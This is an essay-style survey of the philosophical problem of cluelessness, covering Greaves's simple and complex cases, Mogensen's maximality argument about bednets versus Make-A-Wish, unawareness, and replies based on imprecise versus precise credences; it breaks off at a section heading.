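# Cluelessness: can the long-run effects of our actions guide what we do?

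## Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness, in moral philosophy, is being unable to tell which of the available acts would have better consequences when effects on the distant future count as well as near ones. G. E. Moore raised the problem in *Principia Ethica* in 1903. It is most serious for consequentialism, the view that the goodness of consequences alone settles whether an act is right. Other moral theories also give consequences some weight, so they face part of the problem. Effective altruists, people who set out to do as much good as possible with the money or time they give away, choose charities by their estimated results. Some of them accept longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most in at least the most important choices made today. Whether or not they accept longtermism, effective altruists have to believe that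 we can say something about how acts turn out.

The current debate goes back to James Lenman's article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). Lenman starts from acts that change who will exist. Killing someone or deciding to have a child does this obviously, and very many trivial acts do it eventually. The people who come to exist then act, as do their descendants, and nobody can trace the results. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out the argument in numbered steps. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, and the foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of the actual ones, then it is very nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. That conclusion is absurd, the argument goes, because we plainly can tell, so consequentialism is false. In a 2026 paper in *The Journal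 of Ethics*, Joe Slater points out that the argument does not apply to "closed scenarios", cases whose description rules out such spreading effects, though Slater does not expect this to satisfy many people.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts much of Lenman's argument. Anyone who judges an act by its foreseeable effects assumes that including the unforeseeable ones would not reverse the verdict. She examines two familiar defences of that assumption and finds that neither works.

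### Why distant effects neither fade nor cancel

The first defence is that effects die away. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond", and Moore had earlier suggested something similar. Greaves replies with an example in which someone pauses on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them are then in slightly different places for the rest of the day, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Some of the people affected were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. The effects of the pause then include everything that child does that the other possible child would not have done. Most of these effects matter more than one safe crossing, and the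 number of people whose identity the pause affects grows from one generation to the next.

The second defence is that the good and bad effects, however large, will cancel. Greaves appeals to the theory of random walks. In this model, each distant effect is a step of fixed size, and a fair coin decides whether it is good or bad. The average end point over many walks is zero, but the typical distance of a single walk from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. For n steps, the expected distance is close to √(2n/π), or about 80 for 10,000 steps. If helping the old lady is itself worth one step, the chance that the other 10,000 net out at exactly zero is about 0.8 percent, and in nearly half of all cases they make the total effect of helping negative.

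Real effects are not all the same size, but a few enormous ones would only make the final total harder to guess. What could rescue cancellation is a tendency for later effects to undo earlier ones, and the random-walk model leaves that out by assuming that the steps are independent. Without some reason to believe in such a tendency, the foreseeable effects are no guide to which act will in fact turn out better. Greaves accepts this. For any two acts, she concludes, nobody can justifiably have a credence much above 50 percent that either has the better actual consequences. (A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1.)

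### How mirror images drop out of expected value

Our ignorance of long-run effects would be a disaster only if we had to decide by actual consequences. Most consequentialists decide by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) illustrates the appeal of this approach with a psychopath who wires up a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. Even if the coin lands tails and everybody lives, setting up the device was a terrible thing to do, because it created an even chance of billions of deaths.

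Greaves argues that the distant effects of helping an old lady across the road make no difference to the comparison of expected values. Suppose that in one scenario, helping her delays commuters, which changes which children they conceive and eventually leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, while walking past does not. In another scenario, walking past leads to the dictator and helping does not. Let D be the badness of the dictator and p the credence the agent gives to each scenario. The first scenario lowers the expected value of helping, relative to walking past, by p × D, and the second raises it by the same amount, so the two cancel however large D is. Scenarios in which the dictator arises either way, or not at all, do not affect the comparison. The same reasoning applies to every effect of this kind, so the only difference left is the benefit to the old lady of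 getting across safely.

To compare two acts, an agent needs only the difference between their expected values, not the full expected value of each, which would be hopeless to work out. Greaves makes this point against Fred Feldman, who had argued that expected values leave agents even more clueless than actual values do. "Foreseeable" now covers more than what an agent can predict with confidence. An effect that is extremely unlikely on either choice still counts as foreseeable if the choice shifts its probability in a definite direction.

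Greaves calls our ignorance of long-run effects "simple cluelessness" when every story in which one act turns out better has an equally plausible counterpart in which the other does.

Lenman anticipated the appeal to expected value and resisted it. According to the MIT notes, one of his objections is that the only reason to choose by expected value would be that doing so actually produces the best results, which nobody can know. A decent reply, also in the notes, is that there may be independent grounds for thinking that rightness depends on what the agent could reasonably expect. If so, choosing by expected value can be justified without knowing whether it actually produces the best results.

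His other objection concerns why the agent should give the two stories equal credence. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, under which a rational agent gives mutually exclusive propositions equal credence if the evidence gives no more reason to believe one than another. Greaves admits that she needs some such principle. Without it, there would be no grounds for criticizing a person who gives the first story a credence of 0.9 while admitting to having no reason to prefer it.

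The unrestricted principle of indifference contradicts itself, because it gives different credences depending on how the possibilities are divided. This is the problem of multiple partitions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and each book has a cover of a single colour. If a stranger divides the possibilities into red and not red, their credence that the cover is red should be one half. If they divide them into red, green, blue, yellow and something else, it should be one fifth. Common sense about natural ways of dividing the possibilities might settle this case, but it doesn't help with continuous quantities. Suppose a car covers 60 kilometres at a steady speed between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour. Indifference over speeds gives a credence of one half that it went slower than 45. But the same journey took between one and two hours, and going slower than 45 means taking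 more than an hour and twenty minutes. Indifference over times gives that a credence of two thirds. Neither speed nor time is the more natural measure. Many philosophers, including Lenman, have concluded that the principle is false.

Greaves answers that the paradoxes refute only the fully general principle of indifference. Almost any true principle has some false generalisation, so the falsehood of the general version shows little about whether restricted versions are true. Some restricted version also seems hard to do without. For example, a person who knows only that someone is about to toss a coin ought to have a credence of one half in heads. Greaves also points to medical trials, where the standard way of turning results into credences begins from a "flat" prior, which is itself an application of indifference. This example will persuade mainly those who already think, as Bayesians do,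 that the purpose of a trial is to guide degrees of belief. Greaves says that she sides with them against classical statisticians.

Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction on the principle of indifference. But she claims that the old lady is recognisably a case where the principle applies, since each story about a dictator has an exactly as plausible counterpart with the acts swapped. That is an intuition, although one that is hard to give up. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, had reached a similar position, arguing that the principle has no independent defence but that practical rationality as a whole would collapse without it. Hájek remains sceptical of the appeal to indifference even here. If the sceptics are right, a person could rationally refuse to help the old lady out of an arbitrary conviction about dictators,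 an odd result that few of those who reject the principle would want to accept.

### Bednets and the complex problem

There are other cases in which the mirror images are missing. Greaves describes them by three conditions on a pair of acts, A and B:

1. There are some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable effects would tend, systematically and by a wide margin, to be better than B's.
2. There are also some reasons to think the reverse.
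3. It is unclear how to weigh the first set of reasons against the second.

She calls the resulting condition complex cluelessness. Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets and was near the top of charity evaluators' rankings when she wrote. The evaluators' standard calculation counted the deaths that the nets prevent among children under five. Greaves's lecture slides give figures of about $3,000 per child saved, or roughly $50 per year of healthy life, assuming the child lives another 60 years. This part of the assessment rests on reasonably good data.

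The calculation leaves out later effects. A child who survives adds one person to the population for about 60 years and will probably have children in turn. But when fewer children die, parents may change how many they have, by an amount that is difficult to estimate. If the net effect is a larger population, that could be good or bad. If the world is overpopulated, the harm to everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the child. As Greaves says, callous as it may sound, nobody can entirely rule this out, though nobody can be confident of it either. Population is only the most obvious channel. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that foreign-funded health services may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own, and the slides add possible effects on national wealth and, through wealth, on the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks these effects are almost certainly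 larger in total than the benefit of the 60 years, but we don't know whether their net value is positive or negative, even in expectation.

We cannot apply indifference again just because there are arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. The case is symmetrical only when described very coarsely. The possibility that moving a hand to the left might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh is exactly matched by the possibility that keeping the hand still might do so. The arguments that the world has too many people are not matched in this way by the arguments that it has too few, because they concern different things and draw on different evidence. No sensible principle requires a credence of one half in every proposition on which the arguments are inconclusive.

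Some invented numbers may help to show how much depends on this. Let saving the child be worth 60 units, and let the effects through population be worth either plus 300 or minus 300. A donor with credence q that they are good will put the expected value of the donation, compared with keeping the money, at

60 + 300q − 300(1 − q) = 600q − 240.

This is positive when q is above 0.4 and negative below that. So the donor would need evidence good enough to decide between a credence of 0.35 and one of 0.45, but demographers and philosophers disagree about much larger matters on the same question.

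Greaves thinks the worry changes what people do. Some would-be donors hold back because they want more assurance that they would be doing good at all, and others give less as a hedge. These donors are unsure, unlike someone who is convinced, rightly or wrongly, that there are already too many people.

### Imprecise credences

Greaves is much more tentative about the nature of this predicament. She explores a model of imprecise credences, in which an agent's state of belief is represented by a set of probability functions, called the agent's representor, instead of a single one. When the evidence does not favour one probability function over certain others, a rational agent on this model stays neutral and keeps them all. In the invented example, the representor might include every value of q from 0.3 to 0.6, and the expected value of donating then runs from −60 to +120. On this model, an agent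 is clueless when different functions in the representor make different acts best.

The rule "choose the act with the highest expected value" is now incomplete, and Greaves considers three ways to complete it. Under the liberal criterion, an act is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor. Donating and keeping the money are then both permissible. Andreas Mogensen later applied this criterion, also known as the maximality rule, to the same bednet example. Under the restrictive criterion, an act is permissible only if no alternative does better on any function, so neither donating nor keeping the money is permissible. Under the supervaluational criterion, stated most clearly in Greaves's slides, an act is determinately permitted if it is best on all the functions and determinately forbidden if it is best on none. If it is best on some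 functions but not others, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is permitted.

Greaves tests these criteria by asking whether they explain the deep discomfort of having to choose in such cases. The liberal criterion doesn't, because if both acts are permissible, the donor may pick either, like Buridan's ass between two equal piles of hay, and nobody finds that kind of choice distressing. The restrictive criterion yields a moral dilemma, but a strangely bland one. In an ordinary dilemma, every option involves something abhorrent, such as killing an innocent person, whereas here the only thing wrong with either option is that it is impermissible. Since both are equally impermissible, the donor again has no reason not to pick at random.

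The supervaluational criterion does better. Exactly one of the two acts is best on every function in the donor's representor except the one with q at 0.4, where they tie. If we leave that function out, it is determinately true that one act is required and the other forbidden, but indeterminate which. A conscientious donor wants to do what is permitted and has to do something definite, but there is no definite fact about which act is permitted. Greaves finds this account the most promising because it explains why the donor's position is uncomfortable.

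A feeling carries some weight in a choice between theories of rationality, but only if the feeling is itself rational, an assumption Greaves makes explicitly. Hájek also objects to the label "cluelessness", which suggests that there is a fact the agent fails to know. If it is indeterminate which act is right, there is no such fact, and the donor may be perfectly well informed about the situation. Hájek would call the problem indeterminacy, and he regards it as quite separate from Lenman's, which was about the unpredictability of events in the world. The distinction seems correct, and it matters in practice. If it is indeterminate which acts are permissible given the donor's state of belief, the donor could reduce the indeterminacy only by getting new evidence about bednets and populations, not by learning more about that state of belief.

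### Greaves's own doubts

Greaves leaves open whether complex cluelessness is a real phenomenon. An orthodox Bayesian would say that rationality requires definite credences, so the donor should somehow settle on a value of q. On this view, the donor can then choose by expected value as usual and has no rational basis for discomfort. Greaves allows that this view may be correct, and others have since defended it at length.

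Her second doubt is perhaps more damaging, since it comes from her own three conditions, which are satisfied almost everywhere. A government considering a war or a tax rise has substantial reasons on both sides and no agreed scale for weighing them. So does a person choosing a degree course or a job, or wondering whether to have children or give up caffeine. Yet most people do not feel clueless about these decisions. They use their judgment, accept that some of it is arbitrary, and act, and a person who could not do this would seem to be ill. Greaves concludes that either the altruist's paralysis is a pathology too, or the three conditions do not identify its source.

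Greaves notes that altruists make an optional sacrifice solely to do the most good, so not knowing whether they have done any is especially galling. A job has other attractions, and people don't usually take one to improve the distant future. This difference explains why cluelessness bothers altruists more, but it doesn't show that the two groups' evidence differs in what it supports. If donating bednets and choosing a career are alike in that respect, the same theory of permissibility applies to both.

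### Does the distinction hold?

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that simple cases turn into complex ones on closer inspection. For example, the old lady may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger to encourage them to help others. Children brought up on such stories may become more charitable adults, who may be more likely to support effective altruism and pay for bednets, which raises all the same questions about population again. Yim thinks most acts that affect other people will start some chain of this kind, and that somewhere the chain will involve complex cluelessness.

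The chain is speculative, but nobody supposes that leaving grandmothers at the kerb inspires an equal amount of generosity. So Greaves's exact zero cannot be right for the old lady case as a whole. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, reaches the same conclusion more directly, arguing that helping her plainly raises the probability of befriending her or falling in love with her son. He proposes a weaker test, on which cluelessness is simple when there is no reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of either act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.

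Whether this answers Yim depends on how we read "substantially". Each link in the grandchildren's story is weak, and the whole chain might shift the probability of anything important by only a minute amount. But the benefit we are comparing it with, one safe crossing, is also minute. A tiny change in the probability of something that affects millions of people could well outweigh it, in which case it matters whether that change is an increase or a decrease, and nobody knows which it is.

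Friederich's other suggestion, which is more useful here, connects the distinction with one between sensitive and insensitive causation. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in background conditions would break it, as when a pause at the kerb leads to the birth of a particular child. It is insensitive if it would survive such changes, as with the link between smoking and lung cancer. When links are sensitive, it is plausible that each possible result has an equally likely opposite, because nothing about the act favours either one. Insensitive links usually involve some known tendency, and when several tendencies favour different results, we face complex cluelessness. Friederich admits that the line is vague and does not match Greaves's perfectly. For example, a traveller at an unmarked fork who doesn't know which road leads to the harbour faces simple cluelessness, even though the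 link between road and harbour is insensitive.

Still, this suggests that the distinction applies primarily to the ways an act produces its effects, and only derivatively to the act itself. When someone helps the old lady, the altered conceptions still drop out of the expected value, as Greaves argued, but the influence on the grandchildren remains. The argument about mirror images therefore survives Yim's objection, but it is much less reassuring, since there may be few acts, even among small kindnesses, whose distant effects all drop out. Greaves could easily accept this, having already counted the decision to give up caffeine among the complex cases.

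## Mogensen's argument that altruists lose their guidance

Greaves left open whether complex cluelessness is real. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) uses her bednet example to examine what donors could still conclude if it is. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation. A net from the Against Malaria Foundation costs about $4.50 to buy and deliver, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saves the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500. Make-A-Wish arranges treats for critically ill children at an average of about $7,500 each. One boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia spent a day as Batman's sidekick, cheered by thousands of people in the streets of San Francisco. The philosopher Peter Singer grants that such stories are heart-warming, but says effective altruists would give elsewhere because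 saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen thinks Singer should add "all else being equal".

His argument runs as follows:

1. On any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between two acts comes from their possible effects on the long-run future.
2. Our evidence about those effects is so poor that it warrants only imprecise credences.
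3. We cannot rule out the maximality rule, which forbids an act only if some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor.
4. So, for all we can show, someone who wants only to do the most good, impartially considered, need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish.

Nor need that person prefer Make-A-Wish.

Mogensen also discusses a "liberal rule", which is easy to confuse with Greaves's liberal criterion, another name for the maximality rule. Mogensen's liberal rule is stricter, because it permits an act only if at least one function ranks it best or joint best. The two rules always agree when there are only two acts to choose from.

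### The donation in numbers

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put simple figures on the case. Saving the child from malaria is worth 10 units and granting the wish is worth 1. Future generations get 50 if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. If the donor gives to Make-A-Wish, every function in the representor puts the probability of depletion at 0.3, so the expected value is

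1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6.

If the donor pays for nets, the functions disagree. They put the probability of depletion, p, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, and the expected value is

10 + 50(1 − p) − 100p = 60 − 150p.

That is 15 when p is 0.3 and −60 when p is 0.8. The nets do better on functions with p below 0.36 and worse on those above it. Neither charity does better on every function, so both donations are permissible.

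This differs from a tie, in which any small bonus to one donation would make it the better choice. Here, raising the value of the nets by 10 units would only move their range to between −50 and 25, and the donor could still choose either donation.

The sizes are invented, and Kollin and colleagues attach little importance to them, but it does matter where the imprecision lies. Suppose the donor had no idea whether p was 0.3 or 0.8 but was sure that it was the same whichever charity got the money. The nets would then be ahead by 9 on every function, and the maximality rule would require the donor to choose them. Ignorance about the future is a problem for the donor only when it includes ignorance about how the donation affects the future. In the example, six percentage points of extra risk are enough to eliminate the nets' lead.

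### How wide the credences have to be

Mogensen supports the first premise by pointing to how much is at stake. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change of one in ten quadrillion in the probability of extinction matters as much as one life, and nobody could show that a shipment of bednets changes the risk by less than that. Bostrom's figure assumes total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so people who see no value in adding happy lives can reject it. They would still have to explain why centuries of other effects count for less than the life of one child. Mogensen sets aside the answer that later benefits matter less simply because they come later, a view most philosophers reject.

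For the second premise, Mogensen reviews the research behind Greaves's worry about population. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children's lives now makes the population smaller. Many studies find that falling births offset the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. These studies compare countries, follow households or exploit natural experiments, and each method has weaknesses. On whether more people would be good, he notes that larger populations have produced more inventions over the long run of history but have also strained the natural world more.

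All this makes imprecision plausible, but the argument also needs the credences to be so spread out that at least one function favours Make-A-Wish. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove they should be. There is no accepted theory of how wide a representor ought to be. Roger White once suggested that it should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open. James Joyce answered with a counterexample in which a coin is drawn at random from an urn where every coin biased one way has a partner equally biased the other way. The drawn coin could have almost any bias, yet the right credence in heads is exactly one half. Mogensen therefore rests the point largely on intuition, which he considers forceful and widely shared enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it. That is a lot to rest on an intuition when many of the people who share it find it just as obvious that saving the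 child is better.

### Why the maximality rule, and not the worst case

Mogensen likes the maximality rule because it doesn't impose a preference where the functions disagree. The rule has a well-known problem, which comes from Elga's (2010) argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Suppose an agent's credence in some proposition ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and the agent knows that two bets will be offered, one straight after the other. The first pays $15 if the proposition is false and costs $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But across the representor, the expected value of the first bet ranges from $12.50 down to −$5, and the expected value of the second ranges from −$7.50 up to $10. The maximality rule therefore lets the agent refuse each bet in turn and gain nothing.

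Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise credences. Mogensen points out that refusing both bets is irrational only if a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational. It is not absurd to think this can happen. As a whole plan, refusing both bets is $5 worse than taking both on every probability function, so a maximality rule for plans forbids it. A defender of imprecise credences must then explain why someone facing the second bet should care about a plan made before the first.

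An agent who chooses by the worst case avoids the loss. Under this rule, which decision theorists call Γ-maximin, an act's worst case is its lowest expected value on any function, and the best act is the one with the highest worst case. After accepting the first bet, the agent would accept the second, since a certain $5 is better than the worst case of −$5 from the first bet alone. After refusing the first, the agent would refuse the second, because its worst case is −$7.50. Looking ahead, the agent sees that the choice is between $5 and nothing, and takes both bets.

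Mogensen rejects Γ-maximin as far too pessimistic, since it makes everyone act as if the lowest estimate of each option's value were correct. It can also require an agent to give something up to avoid free information, whereas the maximality rule at most permits this. Γ-maximin also wouldn't restore altruists' old guidance. In the donation case, it would require giving to Make-A-Wish, whose lowest expected value is 6, over the nets, whose lowest is −60, even if nearly every function in the representor favoured the nets.

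Mogensen claims only that he knows of no alternative to the maximality rule that is better overall, not that the rule is correct. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, complains that Mogensen does not examine one alternative, which is to trust one's informal sense of what is most effective, as most people do. And because the third premise says only that we cannot rule out the maximality rule, it does not entitle us to say either that a donor must prefer the nets or that the donor needn't.

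### More than two charities

Real donors have more than two options, and adding a third can change the verdict. If the nets are bad because they add to the population, a charity that slows population growth ought to do better than one that grants wishes. Suppose that the expected value of supporting family planning rises steadily from 0 on the function where p is 0.3 to 60 on the one where p is 0.8. Every function now ranks either the nets or family planning above Make-A-Wish, which stays at 6. Mogensen's liberal rule therefore forbids giving to Make-A-Wish. The maximality rule still permits it, because neither rival is better on all the functions. But if family planning started at 8 instead of 0, it would be better than Make-A-Wish on all of them, and the maximality rule would forbid Make-A-Wish too. The nets would remain permissible, since they score 15 where family planning scores 8.

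A donor who can split the gift may not need that improvement. If family planning starts at 0 and effects are proportional to the money given, putting 42 percent into nets and 58 percent into family planning has an expected value of 6.3 at one end of the range and 9.6 at the other, which is better than Make-A-Wish across the whole range.

The liberal rule removes Make-A-Wish more readily, but Mogensen has two objections to it. The first concerns an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would sooner bet on red than on black, and would also sooner bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they prefer known chances to unknown ones. No single probability function makes both preferences correct, so Mogensen thinks the liberal rule rules out a pattern of preferences that seems reasonable. This objection looks weak, because the two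 rules agree on any choice between two acts, so the liberal rule permits each of these bets when each pair is offered separately. His more serious objection is that, under the liberal rule, whether one act beats another can depend on which other acts are available. In the first version of the family planning example, the rule removes Make-A-Wish although neither of the other charities beats it in a direct comparison.

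Mogensen doubts, in any case, that a suitable third option exists. Many programmes that seemed sensible have done nothing or made matters worse, and a family planning charity will have side effects of its own. If its expected value is as unsettled as that of the nets, a mixture of the two is not necessarily better. He conjectures that the same problem arises in comparisons between Make-A-Wish and GiveWell's other leading charities.

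### Projects aimed at the far future

Altruists might escape the problem by working on the long run directly, for instance by spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology, instead of hoping that malaria nets have good long-run effects. Anyone who accepts the first premise has a reason to consider this. Mogensen is sceptical because there is no good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims. People have only tried to steer the whole future of civilisation since about the Enlightenment, and the results will take far longer than anyone can wait. Donors must therefore rely on intuitive guesses about what will work, and such guesses have a poor record in fields where researchers can check them. Mogensen calls for further study but doubts that the maximality rule requires these projects.

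Lack of evidence is not quite enough to support that conclusion. If a project might prevent a catastrophe and could at worst do nothing, it would have a higher expected value than an idle alternative on every probability function that gave it any chance of success. The maximality rule leaves the donor free to choose either option only if some function makes the project worse than the alternative. Mogensen says little about how that would happen.

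Despite this, Mogensen is inclined to think that the usual altruist conclusions about which causes deserve priority are true. In the abstract of the version he published in 2020, he complains that "we lack a compelling decision theory" that supports them while taking both the long run and the depth of our uncertainty seriously. He compares the situation to other sceptical arguments that philosophers cannot answer but do not believe. Buhler objects that Mogensen gives no justification for this leaning. The comparison also seems strained, because people believe in the external world before they meet a sceptic, whereas a ranking of charities rests on an argument about consequences, which is what is in doubt.

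### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Buhler also thinks Mogensen understates our ignorance by leaving out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, has developed a longer argument from such gaps. It centers on unawareness, which means not having thought of some possibilities that bear on a choice. A gambler at a roulette table knows every possible result and is unsure only which will occur. But some outcomes of a donation have never occurred to anyone, and the donor's idea of the others is too vague to put a value on them.

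The possibility that "the nets lead to a larger population" covers futures in which more people means more inventors and futures in which it means exhausted soil. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes dividing such a possibility into more specific versions and keeping every way of weighting them that the evidence allows. If the good version is worth 300 and the bad one −300, and the weight on the good one could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the value of a larger population could be anything from −180 to 180. One act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every weighting. This is the maximality test again, except that the weightings now also reflect the vagueness of the outcomes.

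DiGiovanni uses the term "catch-all" for the outcomes that nobody has thought of. We have some evidence about the catch-all from effects that were once in it and have since been discovered. This makes it hard to treat as a case of simple cluelessness, in which each unknown benefit of an act is matched by an equally likely unknown harm. Suppose a donor who has thought only about population reads Clough's warning about foreign-funded health services. The donor should presumably become a little more worried about undiscovered harms, but how much more depends on how people come to think of possible effects. Enthusiasts tend to notice reasons for acting, timid people tend to notice reasons against, and everyone is limited by what they happen to read and whom they talk to. The donor doesn't know which bias is stronger, and so can infer very little about the unknown effects from the known ones.

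One could reply that if we don't know the direction of a bias, our uncertainty about it is symmetrical. But the bias cancels out of the calculation only if the symmetry is exact, and DiGiovanni thinks each new discovery upsets it.

For a project aimed at the far future to succeed, DiGiovanni says, its intended outcome must be better, all things considered, and the project must bring it about without causing something worse. A campaign about synthetic biology might lead governments to tighten controls, or it might give a would-be attacker the idea. Mogensen's doubts gave no reason to include probability functions on which the project does harm, but possibilities like the second do. They also support his second premise better than intuition alone. How wide the ranges should be is still a matter of judgment, though. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the numbers in the worked examples are made up,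 and regards the lack of any basis for better ones as the point.

In a summary published in 2026, DiGiovanni goes further than Mogensen and concludes that comparing consequences impartially gives us no justification for preferring any act to any other, including doing nothing. Compassion and honesty can still guide a donor, but as values separate from any estimate of what will do the most good.

Greaves's worry about ordinary decisions arises again here, since people who choose a career or give up caffeine haven't thought of everything either. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. People pursuing limited goals often understand how their acts produce results and have a record of success in similar cases, so what they have overlooked seldom reverses their comparison of the options. They have no such understanding or record for an act's total effect on everyone who will ever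 live. The answer therefore works for someone choosing a career only if they are aiming at a good life or some other limited goal. Someone who chooses a career to do the most good is in the same position as the donor.

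## Replies that would restore guidance

The argument that the donor has no reason to prefer bednets to wishes assumes that the donor's credences are imprecise and relies on a decision rule, such as maximality, that gives no verdict when the probability functions disagree. Some critics reject imprecise credences and say the donor should act on a single best guess. Others accept them but change the decision rule.

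### Best guesses that more thought would change

Gregory Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that it is too glib to attach numbers to every distant effect and add them up. But Lewis thinks the mistake is to stop investigating so soon when so much depends on the answer, not to use numbers. For example, a donor might spend a few minutes on the long-run effects of saving children, guess that they balance out, and give. Acting on that estimate would be reasonable if the donor had reached it after a thousand years of study, or could never spare more than those few minutes.

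Lewis calls a credence fragile if more thought or evidence would probably move it a long way, and resilient if not. In cases of simple cluelessness our uncertainty is resilient, because no amount of study will reveal which way of crossing the road leads to better children being conceived. In complex cases our credences are fragile. Lewis expects that an hour's thought, or a decade's, would change our estimate of whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long run, although much uncertainty would remain. Nobody can say beforehand which way the estimate will move, since anyone who could should have moved it already. So we should still use our present guess if the choice cannot wait.

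The invented numbers from the bednet example illustrate why research might be worth so much. The donation had an expected value of 600q − 240, where q is the credence that the population effects are good, and saving the child was worth 60. A donor with q at 0.45 expects 30 units from giving. Suppose research would move q to either 0.15 or 0.75, with equal chances. The donor would keep the money in the first case and give in the second, with expected values of 0 and 210, for an average of 105. That is 75 units more than the donor expects without the research, which exceeds the 60 units from saving the child, and other donors could use the research too. Lewis thinks effective altruists have put too much effort into measuring how many deaths nets prevent and too little into harder questions like this one.

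Lewis also objects to imprecise credences. Under the maximality rule, a single probability function can block a comparison that all the others support, even though people nearly always have some sense of which functions are more plausible. Someone may be unsure whether the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.05 or 0.7 and still find one of these more reasonable than the other. Evidence may also fail to narrow the range. If several studies and then a systematic review all found that nets increase the population, some function in the representor could still give that conclusion a probability below one half. A few such functions could permanently leave the donor without an answer.

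Lewis's most concrete evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 the website Good Judgment Open asked whether another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew very little about the politics of the 27 countries and answered 10 percent. No country did, which gave Lewis a Brier score of 0.02. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 over many questions, and the median forecaster averaged about 0.32 on the same questions. Someone whose range of credences in a referendum extended above one half could not have said that betting against it at even odds was better than not betting. Lewis argues that similar guesswork about the far future should also do better than nothing.

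DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, grants that geopolitical forecasters would waste information by using very wide ranges. How much of their skill carries over to the far future is a separate question, and no forecast about the far future can be checked yet. Small amounts of imprecision also compound. If a project needs three independent steps to succeed, and each has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the project's probability of success is between 0.064 and 0.216. Lewis answers that political forecasters also often have to go beyond any track record, for instance when they decide how much weight to give a rumour about an official's standing. They do, but they find out within months whether they were right. Their record is evidence that hunches work where people can correct them, which is weaker support than Lewis needs.

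### Is a single number more arbitrary than a range?

Most defenders of imprecise credences say that murky evidence cannot justify any exact number. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that such evidence cannot justify an exact range either. In an example she takes from Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and an onlooker has to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. If a credence of 0.5 is arbitrary, so is the range from 0.2 to 0.8, because nothing in the evidence favours it over the range from 0.2 to 0.80001.

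A defender of imprecise credences could say that several ranges are permissible, but then several precise credences would seem permissible too. Using the full range from 0 to 1 would make nearly all our uncertain beliefs maximally vague. Carr thinks the best option is to admit that the range's boundary is blurred and give some probability functions more weight than others. But the weights then look like the agent's credences about which probabilities the evidence supports, and averaging the probabilities with those weights gives a single number again. Carr concludes that unclear evidence calls for uncertainty about which credence is rational, and that an agent can have this uncertainty while keeping a precise credence.

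Carr applies this to James Joyce's example of a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, every number of heads in a hundred tosses is equally likely too, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. That is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether anyone knows enough to call it an unequivocal mistake to bet on the die instead. Carr says no, because an agent can hold the credence of 17/101 while doubting that it is the right one.

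DiGiovanni admits that the ends of a range are partly arbitrary, but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a point. DiGiovanni also thinks the weights in Carr's averaging raise the same difficulty, since intuitions about which functions deserve more weight conflict too. If the weights are imprecise, the averaging does not yield a single number. A person forced to name a number might say 0.45, which shows that they prefer it to other numbers, but not that they should prefer it to suspending judgment.

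For the bednet donor, both views leave much to arbitrary choice. The donation is worth making if q is above 0.4. Carr deliberately offers no way to find the rational credence, so of two donors with the same evidence, one at 0.45 should give and the other at 0.35 should not, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Using a range of credences has a similar problem, because moving its lower end from 0.38 to 0.42 changes the verdict from permitting the donation to requiring it. DiGiovanni's position is more convincing when every reasonable range extends well to both sides of the threshold. Whether they do here depends on the evidence about populations, not on the theory of credence.

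### Greaves and MacAskill on unreasonable credences and research

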